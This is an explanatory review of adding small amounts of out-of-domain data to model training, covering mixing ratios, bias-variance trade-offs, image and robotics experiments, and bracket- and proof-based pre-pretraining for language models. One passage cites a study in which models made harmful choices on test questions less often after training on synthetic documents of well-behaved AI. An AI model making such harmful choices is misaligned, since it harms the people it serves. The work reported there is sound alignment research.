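# Adding rare out-of-domain data to training corpora: what it is for and what it does to models

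## What counts as rare, out-of-domain data, and why anyone adds it

Most of the examples a machine-learning model is trained on normally resemble the work it will do later, but some developers add a small share that have little to do with that work. A company that builds a model for doctors may mix a few thousand general web pages into its medical texts, and a laboratory may add computer code, strings of nested brackets or invented news stories to a corpus of ordinary prose. Developers do this in the hope of improving the model. Sometimes the model improves, sometimes the addition has no noticeable effect, and sometimes the model's behaviour changes on subjects far from the added text.

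The target domain is the kind of input or task the developer wants the model to handle well. Out-of-domain data are training examples from a different distribution, with other kinds of text or images, or the same kinds in different proportions.

### How a model learns from a mixture

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually come next in the training text more probable. This lowers the loss, which is usually the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave those tokens.

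The passages come from several sources, each with its own weight. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey, write the training distribution as a weighted sum of the distributions of the sources, with weights that add up to one. For one target source and one addition the sum has two terms:

P(training) = (1 − r) × P(target) + r × P(added)

Here r is the mixing ratio, the share of the training data (usually measured in tokens) that comes from the added source. It is also the weight of the added text in the training loss.

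If a medical corpus has 1,000,000 documents of about equal length, 5,000 of them from outside medicine, and the model trains on each document once, r is 0.5%. The weight is a sampling rate, so a developer can change it without collecting more documents. If the model trains on each of the 5,000 documents ten times and on the rest once, r rises to nearly 5%.

Language models are trained in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses a large general corpus. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller chosen set, and post-training covers all the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, then trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen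 data in a stage that developers call mid-training. In post-training, it first attempted tasks scored by a program and then imitated demonstrations.

Whether a text counts as out-of-domain depends on the stage of training. General web pages make up most of a model's pretraining data, but they become out-of-domain once the developer fine-tunes that model on medicine.

### Small share, low probability, weak relation

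The phrase "low-probability out-of-domain data" conflates three properties that vary independently: small mixing ratio, low token probability under the model, and weak correlation with the target task.

The mixing ratio describes only the corpus. If the 5,000 extra documents in the medical corpus all contained the proverb "a stitch in time saves nine", they would make up 0.5% of the corpus. The ratio would be the same if they all contained the claim that joy is the colour vermilion instead.

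Rare texts can differ greatly in token probability, which is the probability a model gives to a piece of text before training on it. The proverb "a stitch in time saves nine" and the sentence "joy is the colour vermilion" are both rare, but a model trained on much of the web gives "nine" a probability close to 1 and "vermilion" a very low one. Because the second sentence is surprising in this sense, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) used a text of this kind to study surprise in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*.

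The difference matters because, with the usual loss, the correction to the model's score for the right token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If p is 0.99 for "nine", the correction is 0.01. If p is 0.001 for "vermilion", it is 0.999, about a hundred times as large. Two additions with the same mixing ratio can therefore change the parameters by very different amounts.

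Token probability depends on both the text and the model, so the same text can go from surprising to unsurprising as the model changes. The larger models in *K2-Horizon* have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. With random parameters, a model of that kind gives any token a probability of about four in a million, even in a familiar proverb. A text can also be surprising without being out-of-domain. A case report of a sedative that keeps patients awake belongs in a medical corpus but would still get a low probability.

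The remaining property is how the added text relates to the target task, meaning whether learning it also changes performance on the target. Veterinary records and chess games are both out-of-domain for a model of human medicine, but only the veterinary records are plainly related to it. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) treats this relation as a quantity separate from the number of added examples. In its simplest model, the target data form two classes centred on −μ and μ, and the out-of-domain data form the same two classes shifted along the line by a distance Δ. A small Δ means the data are closely related, however many examples the developer adds.

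Researchers can't measure a Δ directly in real text, so they use proxies. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) measure how close two corpora are by comparing how often each token occurs in them. They define a candidate source's proximity advantage as how much closer it is to the target than ordinary web text is. In the smallest models they trained, with 70 million parameters, the correlation between proximity advantage and later improvement on the target was 0.87.

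Their largest model, with a billion parameters, benefited most from mid-training data that matched the task. With only web text in mid-training, its loss on Python code after fine-tuning was 2.174. A mix with 20% code lowered that to 1.888, while a mix with 12% mathematics left it almost unchanged at 2.175. Less closely related data can still help a little. On school mathematics problems, the code mix lowered the loss from 0.942 to 0.927, and the mathematics mix lowered it to 0.851.

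Token counts measure only surface similarity between texts. A corpus of nested brackets shares hardly any tokens with English and would score as remote, yet it may share a structure with English in which something is opened and later closed. A low proximity score is therefore decent evidence, but not proof, that adding a corpus will not help.

### Two kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between two data distributions. The term has two uses in this subject, and confusing them can lead to faulty arguments.

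One reason to add such data is that the inputs a model receives in use differ from its training data. A model trained on edited medical articles will receive hurried messages from patients, with misspellings and half-remembered drug names. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar gap for language models that call software tools. It tested 21 models on 199 clean cases altered in 22 ways, each based on a documented failure. Misleading tool descriptions lowered accuracy by roughly 40%, and tools that returned an error on the first call lowered it by roughly 30%. Typing errors and rewordings lowered it by less than 5%, so adding misspelt requests to the training data would have addressed the least important part of the gap.

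The other is the change in the training data that the addition causes. Statisticians often measure the distance between two distributions by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any one set of texts. For the mixture above, the distance between the corpus without the addition and the corpus with it equals r times the distance between the target source and the added source, so it is at most r, which is 0.005 in the medical example. The trained model may still change more than this small bound suggests, because a few surprising tokens can have a disproportionate effect on it.

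Changes of this second kind happen often. *Olmix* (2026), a study of data mixing in language-model development, observes that developers keep adding, removing, splitting and revising datasets while they build a model, but most methods for choosing mixing weights assume a fixed set of datasets.

Adding out-of-domain data always changes the training corpus, and the change is meant to make the corpus more like the data the model will receive in use. Five thousand patient messages and five thousand chess games would change a medical corpus by about the same amount, but only the patient messages would bring it closer to that data.

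### The reasons developers give

The most common reason for adding rare, out-of-domain data is coverage, the range of inputs for which the training data contains something relevant. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, cites coverage as the reason for keeping general pretraining text in the mid-training mix. The share of that text falls from 13% to 9% as more specialised data comes in.

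Another reason to add out-of-domain data is to limit overfitting. A model that trains on a small dataset many times begins to memorise it, and its loss on new text from the same domain rises. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) mix general text into such a dataset as a regulariser, to discourage the model from fitting it too closely.

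Developers also add out-of-domain data to protect a model's existing skills. Training on new data tends to erode abilities learned in earlier stages, which researchers call forgetting. The standard remedy is replay, which means mixing data from an earlier stage into a later one. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both overfitting and the preservation of base knowledge as reasons for keeping 10% pretraining data in the first part of mid-training.

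Other developers want a model to learn patterns from one kind of data that it can use in another. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models on formal languages, which are sets of artificial strings that follow exact rules, before training them on English. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way reached the same loss on natural language as one that skipped the formal languages, with 33% fewer training tokens.

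The last reason is to teach the model concepts or behavior that should show up later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic forum posts to pretraining so that the model would form a clearer internal concept of toxicity, which made toxic output easier to suppress afterwards. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well, making up about 1% of the data, and the share of harmful choices on their main set of test questions fell from 45% to 9%.

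These aims call for different data. Replay uses text that the model already predicts well. Formal languages are hard for the model to predict at first, and they are useful because of what it has to learn to predict them. Advice to add "some out-of-domain data" is therefore of little use without a stated aim.

"Small" is no better defined. Bethune and colleagues found that 1% general text was enough to prevent forgetting in their experiments, Reflection used 10%, and Li and colleagues went up to 25% toxic posts, a deliberately exaggerated level. Percentages also don't show the absolute amount of data. The 1% that Tice and colleagues added to pretraining was 5 billion tokens, while the largest fine-tuning sets in Bethune and colleagues' experiments held 30 million.

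### Where the coverage idea took shape

An early explicit statement of the coverage argument came from robotics. Simulators produce labelled images with little effort, but a model trained on them often fails on real camera images. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, made the simulator more varied instead of more realistic. For every training image they randomised the textures, lights, camera position and clutter on a table, and painted objects in flat colours, gradients and checker patterns that no real table would show. They hypothesised that with enough variety the real world would look to the model like "just another variation".

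Tobin and colleagues tested the model on 480 webcam images of eight geometric shapes. It located the shapes to within about 1.5 cm on average, against 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images, so the gap had narrowed but not closed. Others had already varied friction or textures in simulators. Tobin and colleagues added a task that required precision and, in several cases, a model trained without any real photographs. Their method, which they called domain randomisation, is a precursor to adding rare out-of-domain data rather than an example of it, because all the task data came from outside the target domain.

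The method is still in use. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that robot models trained on clean simulated data performed poorly in the real world, and that results were best when background, lighting, clutter, table height and camera position all varied at once. Many developers now combine simulated and real data. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites a case in which training on both raised average success across six real tasks from 45% to 83%.

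*Physics Filtering Favors the Generalization of Robot Learning* (2026) repeats the long-standing objection that randomisation aims at average performance over many environments and so gives up accuracy in any one of them. Zhou and colleagues, who applied the method to tool-using language models, measured no such loss. Their model scored 0.643 on clean inputs, compared with 0.638 for the version without randomisation, though the margins of error, 0.065 on each, leave room for a modest loss. Their model also recovered about 27% of the accuracy lost to failing tools, a disturbance they had kept out of its training.

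A year after Tobin's paper, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) applied a different version of the idea to image classification. A classifier trained to recognise ten kinds of object will assign one of the ten to any image, often with high confidence. The paper added unrelated images without class labels to the training data. It also added a second term to the loss, with a weight of 0.5, that penalised the classifier for not spreading its probability evenly over the classes on these images. The aim was a model with low confidence on unfamiliar images, including kinds not among those added.

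Outlier exposure worked well. For a classifier trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 images, a threshold that caught 95% of anomalies also wrongly flagged 34.9% of ordinary images before outlier exposure and 9.5% after it. A house-number classifier learned to flag emojis even though the only outliers it had been exposed to were natural photographs. The choice of outliers mattered, however. A classifier exposed to images distorted with noise memorised the look of the noise and became no better at spotting other anomalies.

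In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add unexpected objects to street scenes and trained detectors to mark them as unknown. These objects made up 16% of the labelled objects in the main training set. On a benchmark of real road obstacles, their best detector reached an average precision of 57.6%, against 48.5% for the strongest earlier method. On ordinary traffic objects, a detector trained this way scored 40.6, slightly below the 42.2 of one trained without added outliers. The accuracy of the labels on the generated objects affected the detectors' performance more than the number of objects or what they depicted.

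## Off-target images in a small training set: help that turns into harm

The same kind of out-of-domain data can help a model in small amounts and hurt it in larger ones. De Silva and colleagues showed this for some image classifiers. As they added images from outside the target task to a small training set, the error on the target task first fell and then rose, even though all the added images came from the same distribution. They explained the result with a one-dimensional model simple enough to solve by hand.

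### The arithmetic of a shifted threshold

This is the model from the previous section, with target classes 0 and 1 centred on −μ and μ and the out-of-domain classes shifted by Δ, here to the right. Every example is a single number, and each class follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The developer has n target examples and m out-of-domain examples, half of them in each class, and trains one classifier on the whole set without marking which examples are out-of-domain. The classifier averages the examples in each class, puts a threshold halfway between the two averages and assigns every number above it to class 1. The best threshold for the target data is 0.

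The trained threshold differs from 0 for two reasons. One is chance, since a different sample would have given different class averages. Each class average is taken over (n + m)/2 examples and has a variance of 2σ²/(n + m), so the midpoint has a variance of σ²/(n + m). Added examples reduce this part of the error as much as target examples do.

The other reason is the shift. The added examples make up a share m/(n + m) of the data, which is the mixing ratio r, and on average they drag the threshold to the right by mΔ/(n + m). Statisticians call this systematic miss the bias. The expected squared distance of the threshold from 0 is the variance plus the square of the bias:

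mean squared error = σ²/(n + m) + (mΔ/(n + m))²

The first few added examples cost almost nothing, because the variance falls in proportion to m while the squared bias grows with m². Later the bias takes over. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives the number of added examples at which the error is lowest:

m* = nσ² / (2nΔ² − σ²)

This holds if 2nΔ² is greater than σ². If the shift is smaller than that, the error keeps falling however much the developer adds.

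For example, if n = 100, σ = 10 and Δ = 2, the formula gives the lowest error at about 14 added examples. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

| Added examples (m) | Variance | Squared bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 33 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

With 33 added examples the benefit is gone, and with 100 the error is 50% higher than with none. With unlimited added data, the error would approach Δ² = 4, the error of a model trained only on out-of-domain data.

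The paper's appendix derives the same mean and variance for the threshold. For Δ = 1.6, De Silva and colleagues report the lowest classification error at m = 28, while the formula above gives m = 24, but the error barely changes between the two values.

The added examples barely change the error rate, though. With the paper's μ = 5, the two classes overlap so much that even the best possible threshold misclassifies 30.85% of the target data. The paper's formula gives an error of 30.94% with no added examples, and adding 100 raises that by only about 0.04 percentage points. The model explains why the curve turns, but it can't be used to estimate how much a real classifier would gain or lose.

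### Why the effect fades as target data grows

Substituting m* into the error formula shows that the best addition lowers the mean squared error by a fraction σ²/(4nΔ²), which is about 6% in the illustration. With 1,000 target examples instead of 100, the reduction is about 0.6%. The best number of added examples hardly changes, from 14 to 13, so the best mixing ratio drops from 12.5% to 1.25%. A large target set leaves little variance to remove, so the added data bring mostly bias.

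De Silva and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the number of target images in two image tasks. The dip appeared with few target images and became shallow or vanished with more. What counts as few depends on how noisy the task is. In a version of the one-dimensional model with σ = 16, the dip was still visible at 500 target examples.

### Rotated, blurred and sketched images

For the experiments with real images, De Silva and colleagues used three convolutional networks, the smallest with 120,000 parameters. In each run they drew a fixed set of target images, added growing numbers of other images and measured the error on target images only. They repeated most experiments ten times. When the added images were rotated or blurred versions of the target classes, they left out altered copies of images already in the target set, so that no picture was in the training set twice.

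| Target task | Target images | Added images | Error on the target as more are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird or cat (CIFAR-10) | 100 | The same classes, rotated | Falls for small angles; falls, then rises for large ones |
| Frog or horse (CIFAR-10) | 100 | The same classes, blurred | Falls for light blur; falls, then rises for heavy blur |
| Ten handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | Rotated digits | Falls, then rises for larger angles |
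| Photos of dogs, elephants and horses (PACS) | 30 | Sketches of the same animals | Falls, then rises |
| Photos of birds and planes (DomainNet) | 50 | The same classes in other styles | Falls, then rises for some styles |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10 part of CINIC-10) | 100 | ImageNet pictures of the same kinds | Falls throughout |

The last row is the exception that the formula predicts. CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken images from ImageNet, a much larger collection, and the two sources look alike. The added images lowered the error more slowly than extra CIFAR-10 images did, but the error did not start to rise as more were added.

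The clearest harm came when off-target images far outnumbered target images. With bird and cat images rotated by 60° or 135°, the error was higher at 20 rotated images per target image, or 95% of the training set, than with fewer. In the smallest network, adding 50 images per target image, each rotated by 135°, raised the error above its level with no added images. A developer who finds that a few off-target images help therefore can't infer that many will, but these experiments don't show that a 1% addition is dangerous.

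The error also fell and then rose when the added images showed different kinds of objects. With birds and cats as the target, adding more and more ships and trucks produced this pattern whether there were 50, 100 or 200 target images, though it was harder to see at 50 because the runs varied so much. The network treats all the images as one two-class problem, so ships and trucks share labels with birds and cats. One plausible reason the ships and trucks helped at all is that a network with 100 training images has hardly learned to detect edges and textures, which pictures of trucks also contain.

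A harder DomainNet task had 40 kinds of animal and only five target photos of each. Two of the three added styles produced a reversal from help to harm. However, the networks performed poorly throughout, with an error of about 85% compared with 97.5% for random guessing, and the experiment had only three runs.

### What did and did not remove the reversal

De Silva and colleagues tried three standard remedies on the task with birds, cats, ships and trucks. The first was augmentation by randomly cropping and mirroring the training images. The second was pretraining on 14,000 ImageNet pictures of birds and cats, then fine-tuning on the mixed set. Both lowered the error overall, but it still rose as the share of ships and trucks grew. The error also rose with the third remedy, which was to retune the training settings for every value of m on held-out target images.

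The formula suggests that augmentation and pretraining mainly reduce the variance, because they make up for a shortage of target data. Neither marks the ship and truck images as belonging to another task, so the bias remains.

What worked was to give the added images less weight in the loss. In the one-dimensional model, this amounts to computing one threshold from the target examples and another from the added ones, then averaging the two with a weight w on the second. The error becomes

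mean squared error = (1 − w)²σ²/n + w²(σ²/m + Δ²)

and it is lowest when w equals σ²/n divided by the sum of σ²/n, σ²/m and Δ². In the earlier illustration with 100 added examples, the best w is 1/6 and the error is 0.83. Without weighting it was 1.50, and with no added examples 1.00. More added data then never does harm, because the developer can always lower w to compensate.

This is a special case of a result that Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024) give in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* for averages in any number of dimensions. With the best weight, a mixture is more accurate than target data alone however distant the added data are, although the gain shrinks with distance. They trace this to Stein's paradox, the finding that moving an average slightly towards an arbitrary point can make it more accurate.

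The best weight depends on Δ, which the developer doesn't know, so Jain and colleagues recommend choosing the weight by its performance on held-out target examples. They tested this on 25,000 film reviews from IMDB, with reviews from Rotten Tomatoes as the addition. As the number of added reviews grew, performance could get worse with unweighted mixing but kept improving with well-weighted mixing.

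Weighting removed the reversal in the image experiments as well. De Silva and colleagues found that the best weight on the target images was very close to 1 but never exactly 1, so even distant images helped a little. Giving the two sources equal total weight was enough with PACS, but with the CIFAR-10 tasks it was enough only when they also used augmentation. Filling at least half of every training batch with target images also helped, since a random batch may contain almost none when the added images far outnumber them.

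In theory, weighting might not work in neural networks, because a large network can fit all its training data perfectly, and once both losses are zero, their weights no longer matter. Weighting still made a difference, perhaps because the loss gets close to zero without reaching it.

De Silva and colleagues call this a proof of concept because it requires knowing which examples are out-of-domain and having spare target data for choosing the weight. The first requirement is hard to meet if the outside data slipped in unnoticed, which was their main worry. A developer who adds such data on purpose already knows which examples are out-of-domain, but one with only 100 target images may not want to set any aside.

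### What the general bounds predict

The standard theory of learning from two domains is older. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the target error of a classifier trained on a weighted mixture. If w is again the weight on the out-of-domain data, the limit exceeds the best achievable error by roughly

√(d × ((1 − w)²/n + w²/m)) + wA

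with constants and logarithms left out. Here d measures how flexible the classifier is, and A combines the distance between the domains with the error of the best single classifier for both.

The bound also trades variance against bias, but it leads to different advice. Once n reaches d/A², the best weight on outside data is zero, even if the supply is infinite. With values that Ben-David and colleagues chose to resemble a real task, that happens at about 3,130 target examples. The advice differs because the bound adds wA for distance, which is noticeable as soon as w rises above zero. The exact formula for the threshold adds w²Δ² instead, which is almost nothing when w is very small, so giving outside data a very small weight always helps.

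Ben-David and colleagues also conclude that a very small outside set should be ignored, the reverse of what the image experiments found. But with 1,000 target examples and 10 outside ones, their formula for the best weight still gives the outside examples about 0.4% of the weight, a little under half of what equal treatment would give them.

An upper bound on the error need not have the same shape as the error. When De Silva and colleagues computed the bound for their one-dimensional model, it was too loose to be informative and did not show the dip. They cite the 2010 work as advising against out-of-domain data in training, which is a little unfair, because that work includes an experiment that used reviews of other products to help classify clothing reviews as positive or negative, and intermediate weights gave the best results.

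Both lines of work assume that the developer has some target examples. *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reuses several of the same image datasets to study targets missing from the training data, the situation the coverage argument is about. Its theory uses the convex hull of the training domains, which is the set of all distributions made by mixing those domains in any proportions.

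For a new domain inside the hull, their bound on the error is a weighted average of the errors on the training domains, plus 2ε, plus a term for differences in labelling, where ε is the largest distance between any two distributions in the hull. For a domain outside the hull, δ + ε replaces 2ε, where δ is the distance from the new domain to the hull. This bound is looser because they treat a domain as outside only if δ is greater than ε.

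In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on bird and cat images at 0° and 60° and tested them at other angles. More training data steadily lowered the error when the test angle was close to the training angles, but at large angles the error stayed high and did not fall steadily. In another experiment, they trained ten algorithms on digits at five of six angles from 0° to 75° and tested them on the sixth. All ten did poorly when the missing angle was 0° or 75°, the two ends of the range.

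These results support adding varied data when the developer can't predict the inputs, but they don't justify adding the strangest data available. A very remote training domain enlarges the hull but also raises ε, which weakens the guarantee by loosening the bound for everything inside it.

### How much of this carries over to language models

The one-dimensional classifier has a single threshold, and every shifted example moves it. A language model can usually infer the kind of text from context, so training on English sentences need not shift its predictions for German ones. The squared-bias term may then be small or absent.

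Pretraining experiments fit that view. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 language-model training runs on mixtures of a scarce target text and an abundant general one. In the main series, the target was German and the general text was English. With 50 million tokens of German, the best mixture was 90.5% English for a model with 101 million parameters and 98.1% English for one with 539 million. At those proportions, training made up to about 20 passes over the German text, whereas the usual advice for training on a single source is to stop at about four.

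The German loss was lowest at an intermediate mixture, so the curve resembles the one for images, but the causes differ. With too little English, the model trained on the same German text repeatedly until it memorised it. With too much English, it trained on too little German, because Sedova and colleagues fixed the total amount of training, so every English token replaced a German one. In the image experiments, all the target images stayed in the training set and the others were added to them. The formula that Sedova and colleagues fitted to their runs counts English tokens only as useful data and has no term for harm from the English text itself.

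Added text can also help in ways that the variance term doesn't capture. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), a study of scarce Arabic text mixed with English, separates the reduction in overfitting from the English text's other benefits. Samples from a shifted bell curve can help only by reducing overfitting, but English text also contains facts and patterns of reasoning that a small Arabic corpus may lack.

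Fine-tuning is closer to the image experiments, since the datasets are small. *COMPASS* (2026) fine-tuned Phi4-mini on one target language at a time and added data from other languages, in amounts from 20% to 200% of the target set. Many languages did best with no more added data than target data, and the gains eventually shrank with larger additions. The paper's explanation is that the trained parameters came to fit the added languages more than the target. Those parameters belonged to adapters, which are small modules attached to a model that otherwise stays fixed, and their limited capacity may force the kind of compromise that the single threshold makes.

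The benefit of outside data can rise and then fall for a different reason than in the threshold model. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) analyses linear models with more parameters than examples, a property they share with many neural networks. In these models, outside data helps up to an optimal number of examples, and any more reduces the benefit. But the outside data lowers the bias and raises the variance, the reverse of its effect in the threshold model. Formal languages can also help a language model in moderate amounts and less in large ones, but we can't infer the cause from the shape of the curve alone.

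Some failures don't seem to fit either account. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports experiments that combined 1,000 examples from a specialised domain with 9,000 general ones. The general examples usually helped, but with Qwen3-8B, one method of selecting them led to a drop of 49.8 points on a test of financial text. The paper's hypothesis is that poor examples more easily disrupt models that start out strong. That is a guess, but such a large drop looks more like a training run gone wrong than the gradual effect of a shifted average.

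## Formal languages, procedural data and code in language training

In most of the image experiments, the added pictures showed the same kinds of objects as the target pictures. Developers of language models sometimes add data much further from the target, such as strings of brackets, the output of sorting programs and computer code. These data share some structure with English prose but little or none of its subject matter.

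### Brackets before English

A Dyck language is a set of strings in which all the brackets balance. In the string `([{}])`, each pair closes before the pair around it, much as one clause sits inside another in a sentence. The shuffled variant only requires every opening bracket to have a closing partner later, so pairs may cross, as in `([{])}`. The links between words cross in a similar way in some Swiss German constructions. To predict either kind of string, a model must track which brackets are still open. Predicting English takes a similar skill, as in "the keys that the man lost are rusty", where the form "are" depends on "keys", five words back.

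In a stage they call pre-pretraining, Hu and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on formal languages. It started with random parameters and learned to predict the strings, in which numbers represented the brackets. The second stage used English web text without these bracket strings, so any benefit from the first stage had to come through the parameters learned in that stage.

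Most of their models had 160 million parameters and trained on about 665 million tokens of English. The first stage lasted between 30 and 260 million tokens, or 500 to 4,000 parameter updates. The table gives the results for four formal languages, each at its best duration, and for the controls. The grammar score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The list test measures the loss on passages that contain the same list of words twice.

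| First-stage data | Example | Loss on English | Grammar score | Loss on list test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.780 | 71.0% | 3.393 |
| Nested brackets, one type | `((()))` | 3.760 | 71.7% | 3.373 |
| Nested brackets, 64 types | `([{}])` | 3.743 | 71.9% | 3.338 |
| Shuffled brackets, 64 types | `([{])}` | 3.741 | 71.8% | 3.297 |
| Copying | `123123` | 3.792 | 71.4% | 3.341 |
| English web text | | 3.754 | 71.0% | 3.354 |
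| Random whole numbers | | 3.798 | 71.2% | 3.409 |
| Random zeros and ones | | 3.810 | 71.2% | 3.416 |

Shuffled brackets worked best with 500 updates of first-stage training, the shortest duration tested, and nested brackets of 64 types worked best with about 1,000. Copying did not lower the loss on English at any duration. For the three bracket languages, the loss fell after a little first-stage training and rose again after more. The bias-variance account of the image experiments doesn't directly apply here, because the second stage includes no brackets that could bias the model.

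The improvement in loss was small but widespread. After a first stage of training on shuffled brackets, the model had a lower loss on 99.8% of the test documents. The grammar gains are less convincing, since they are all below one percentage point and the score without a first stage is uncertain by 1.1 points.

In the small model, each token of shuffled brackets replaced about 7.2 tokens of English, compared with about 6.7 for each token in the control, which used English in the first stage. This control is not the same as longer training, because each stage begins by raising the learning rate gradually. Most of the small model's saving therefore seems to come from having a separate first stage on structured data, and only a little from the brackets themselves. In the one-billion-parameter model, each token of brackets replaced about 17 tokens of English, which accounts for the 33% saving,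 but that result comes from a single run.

### What the random strings rule out

Both kinds of random string raised the loss on English, even though those runs also had 500 updates, like the run with shuffled brackets. This rules out the simplest explanation of the benefit, that any training before English helps because it moves the parameters away from their random starting values.

Random strings lack regularities of every kind, so the control doesn't show that bracket matching in particular matters. Hu and colleagues tested this with imitation strings that had the same frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples as the real bracket strings but ignored the rule that every bracket must close. All the imitations worked less well than the real strings, and those that matched only single-symbol frequencies did worst.

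A later experiment weakens the contrast between brackets and random strings. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a model of the same size and drew random tokens from its whole vocabulary of about 50,000. Training on these tokens first did no harm, with a loss of 3.621 compared with 3.627 without a first stage. Shuffled brackets were hardly better than random tokens, at 3.619, and only a third kind of string was clearly better, at 3.603.

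### Sorted lists, proofs and random networks

The better strings in that experiment came from 1,000 small recurrent neural networks, an older type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time. Guo and colleagues gave these networks random weights and never trained them. The networks' output looks like noise, but each symbol depends on the ones before it. After 500 updates on this output, the main model trained on English text mixed with a fixed share of random-token sequences.

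The reduction in loss grew with the noise, from 0.024 on clean text to 0.057 when half the sequences were random. The 0.024 is a general benefit, and only the increase above it counts as robustness. In a one-billion-parameter model with 15% noise, a first stage of 65 million tokens let the model match the usual final loss with 49% less English. The reduction was also larger on low-quality web pages, full of advertising fragments and directory listings, than on cleaner ones. Shuffled brackets had little effect on either.

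At the start of the English stage, the models that had trained on the networks' output attended more strongly from one corrupted token to another than untrained models did, so the effect didn't come from a tendency to ignore noise. The pretrained models reduced this attention within the first 2,000 updates, while the other models came to rely on it more.

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used procedural data, the output of simple programs such as ones that sort a list, remove duplicates (turning 1 2 2 into 1 2) or merge two lists. With 2.1 million tokens of this data, models of about 124 million parameters reached the usual loss on web text with 55% of the text, and the usual loss on code with 67% of the code. The procedural tokens amounted to 0.3% of the full web corpus and 0.2% of the code. For mathematics problems, the model needed 10.4 million procedural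 tokens and still needed 86% of the original data.

The savings were smaller at 1.3 billion parameters. After 82 million procedural tokens, the model needed 66% of the web text or 75% of the code.

These experiments also suggest why the curve can turn upwards. For removing duplicates and merging lists, the loss on web text was lowest when the model had learned the procedural task moderately well, and higher when it had learned it very well, probably because it had become too specialised. For sorting, the loss on web text kept falling as the model got better at the task.

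In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal proofs and then on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. In the proof stage, the model received premises, the steps so far and the conclusion to reach, and learned to predict the next step. For instance, it should derive "Q" from "P implies Q" and "P". The proof generator had 247 such rules.

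A model trained first on proofs reached an average accuracy of 80% on 17 language tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model without the proofs. Its final average was 87.4%, compared with 80.3% for a model trained first on brackets, 76.8% for one trained first on procedural data and 77.3% for one with no first stage. The proofs lowered perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, by only about 1%, the same as brackets did.

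The 10-point lead over no first stage calls for caution because each figure comes from one run. Cheng and colleagues also kept only tasks on which at least one model with a symbolic first stage reached 80%, which excluded any task on which only the ordinary model did well.

### Larger models, other languages and fine-tuning

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues ran the largest test so far in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026). They trained models on four pretraining corpora, three of which included code and mathematics. The first stage again had 500 updates, but with much larger batches, so it used about a billion tokens.

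In models given 21 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining, a first stage of shuffled brackets raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at one billion and 1.3 at three billion. A first stage of ordinary text instead changed the average by −0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 points at the same sizes. Most of the gain therefore came from the brackets themselves, unlike in Hu and colleagues' small model.

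The gain also lasted through longer training. On one corpus, the three-billion-parameter model trained with brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the model trained without them scored 62.0 after 84 billion. A seven-billion-parameter model gained 0.6 points on average over its training. Brackets brought no gain on OLMo3, one of the four corpora, at either one or three billion parameters, and Yamaguchi and colleagues couldn't find out why.

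Small models benefit less consistently in languages other than English. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) trained models on one of four bracket languages before training them on one of six European languages. They used two tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and ran each setup with three random seeds. For the smallest models, all three runs improved in seven of the eight English setups, but in only 13 of the 40 setups in the other five languages. In six of those 40, all three runs got worse. Across all six languages, 15 of 24 setups improved consistently with the Llama tokenizer, compared with five of 24 with the Gemma tokenizer, which splits the numbers standing for brackets into separate digits. Most of the experiments in larger models used a single seed, so their smaller gains deserve some suspicion.

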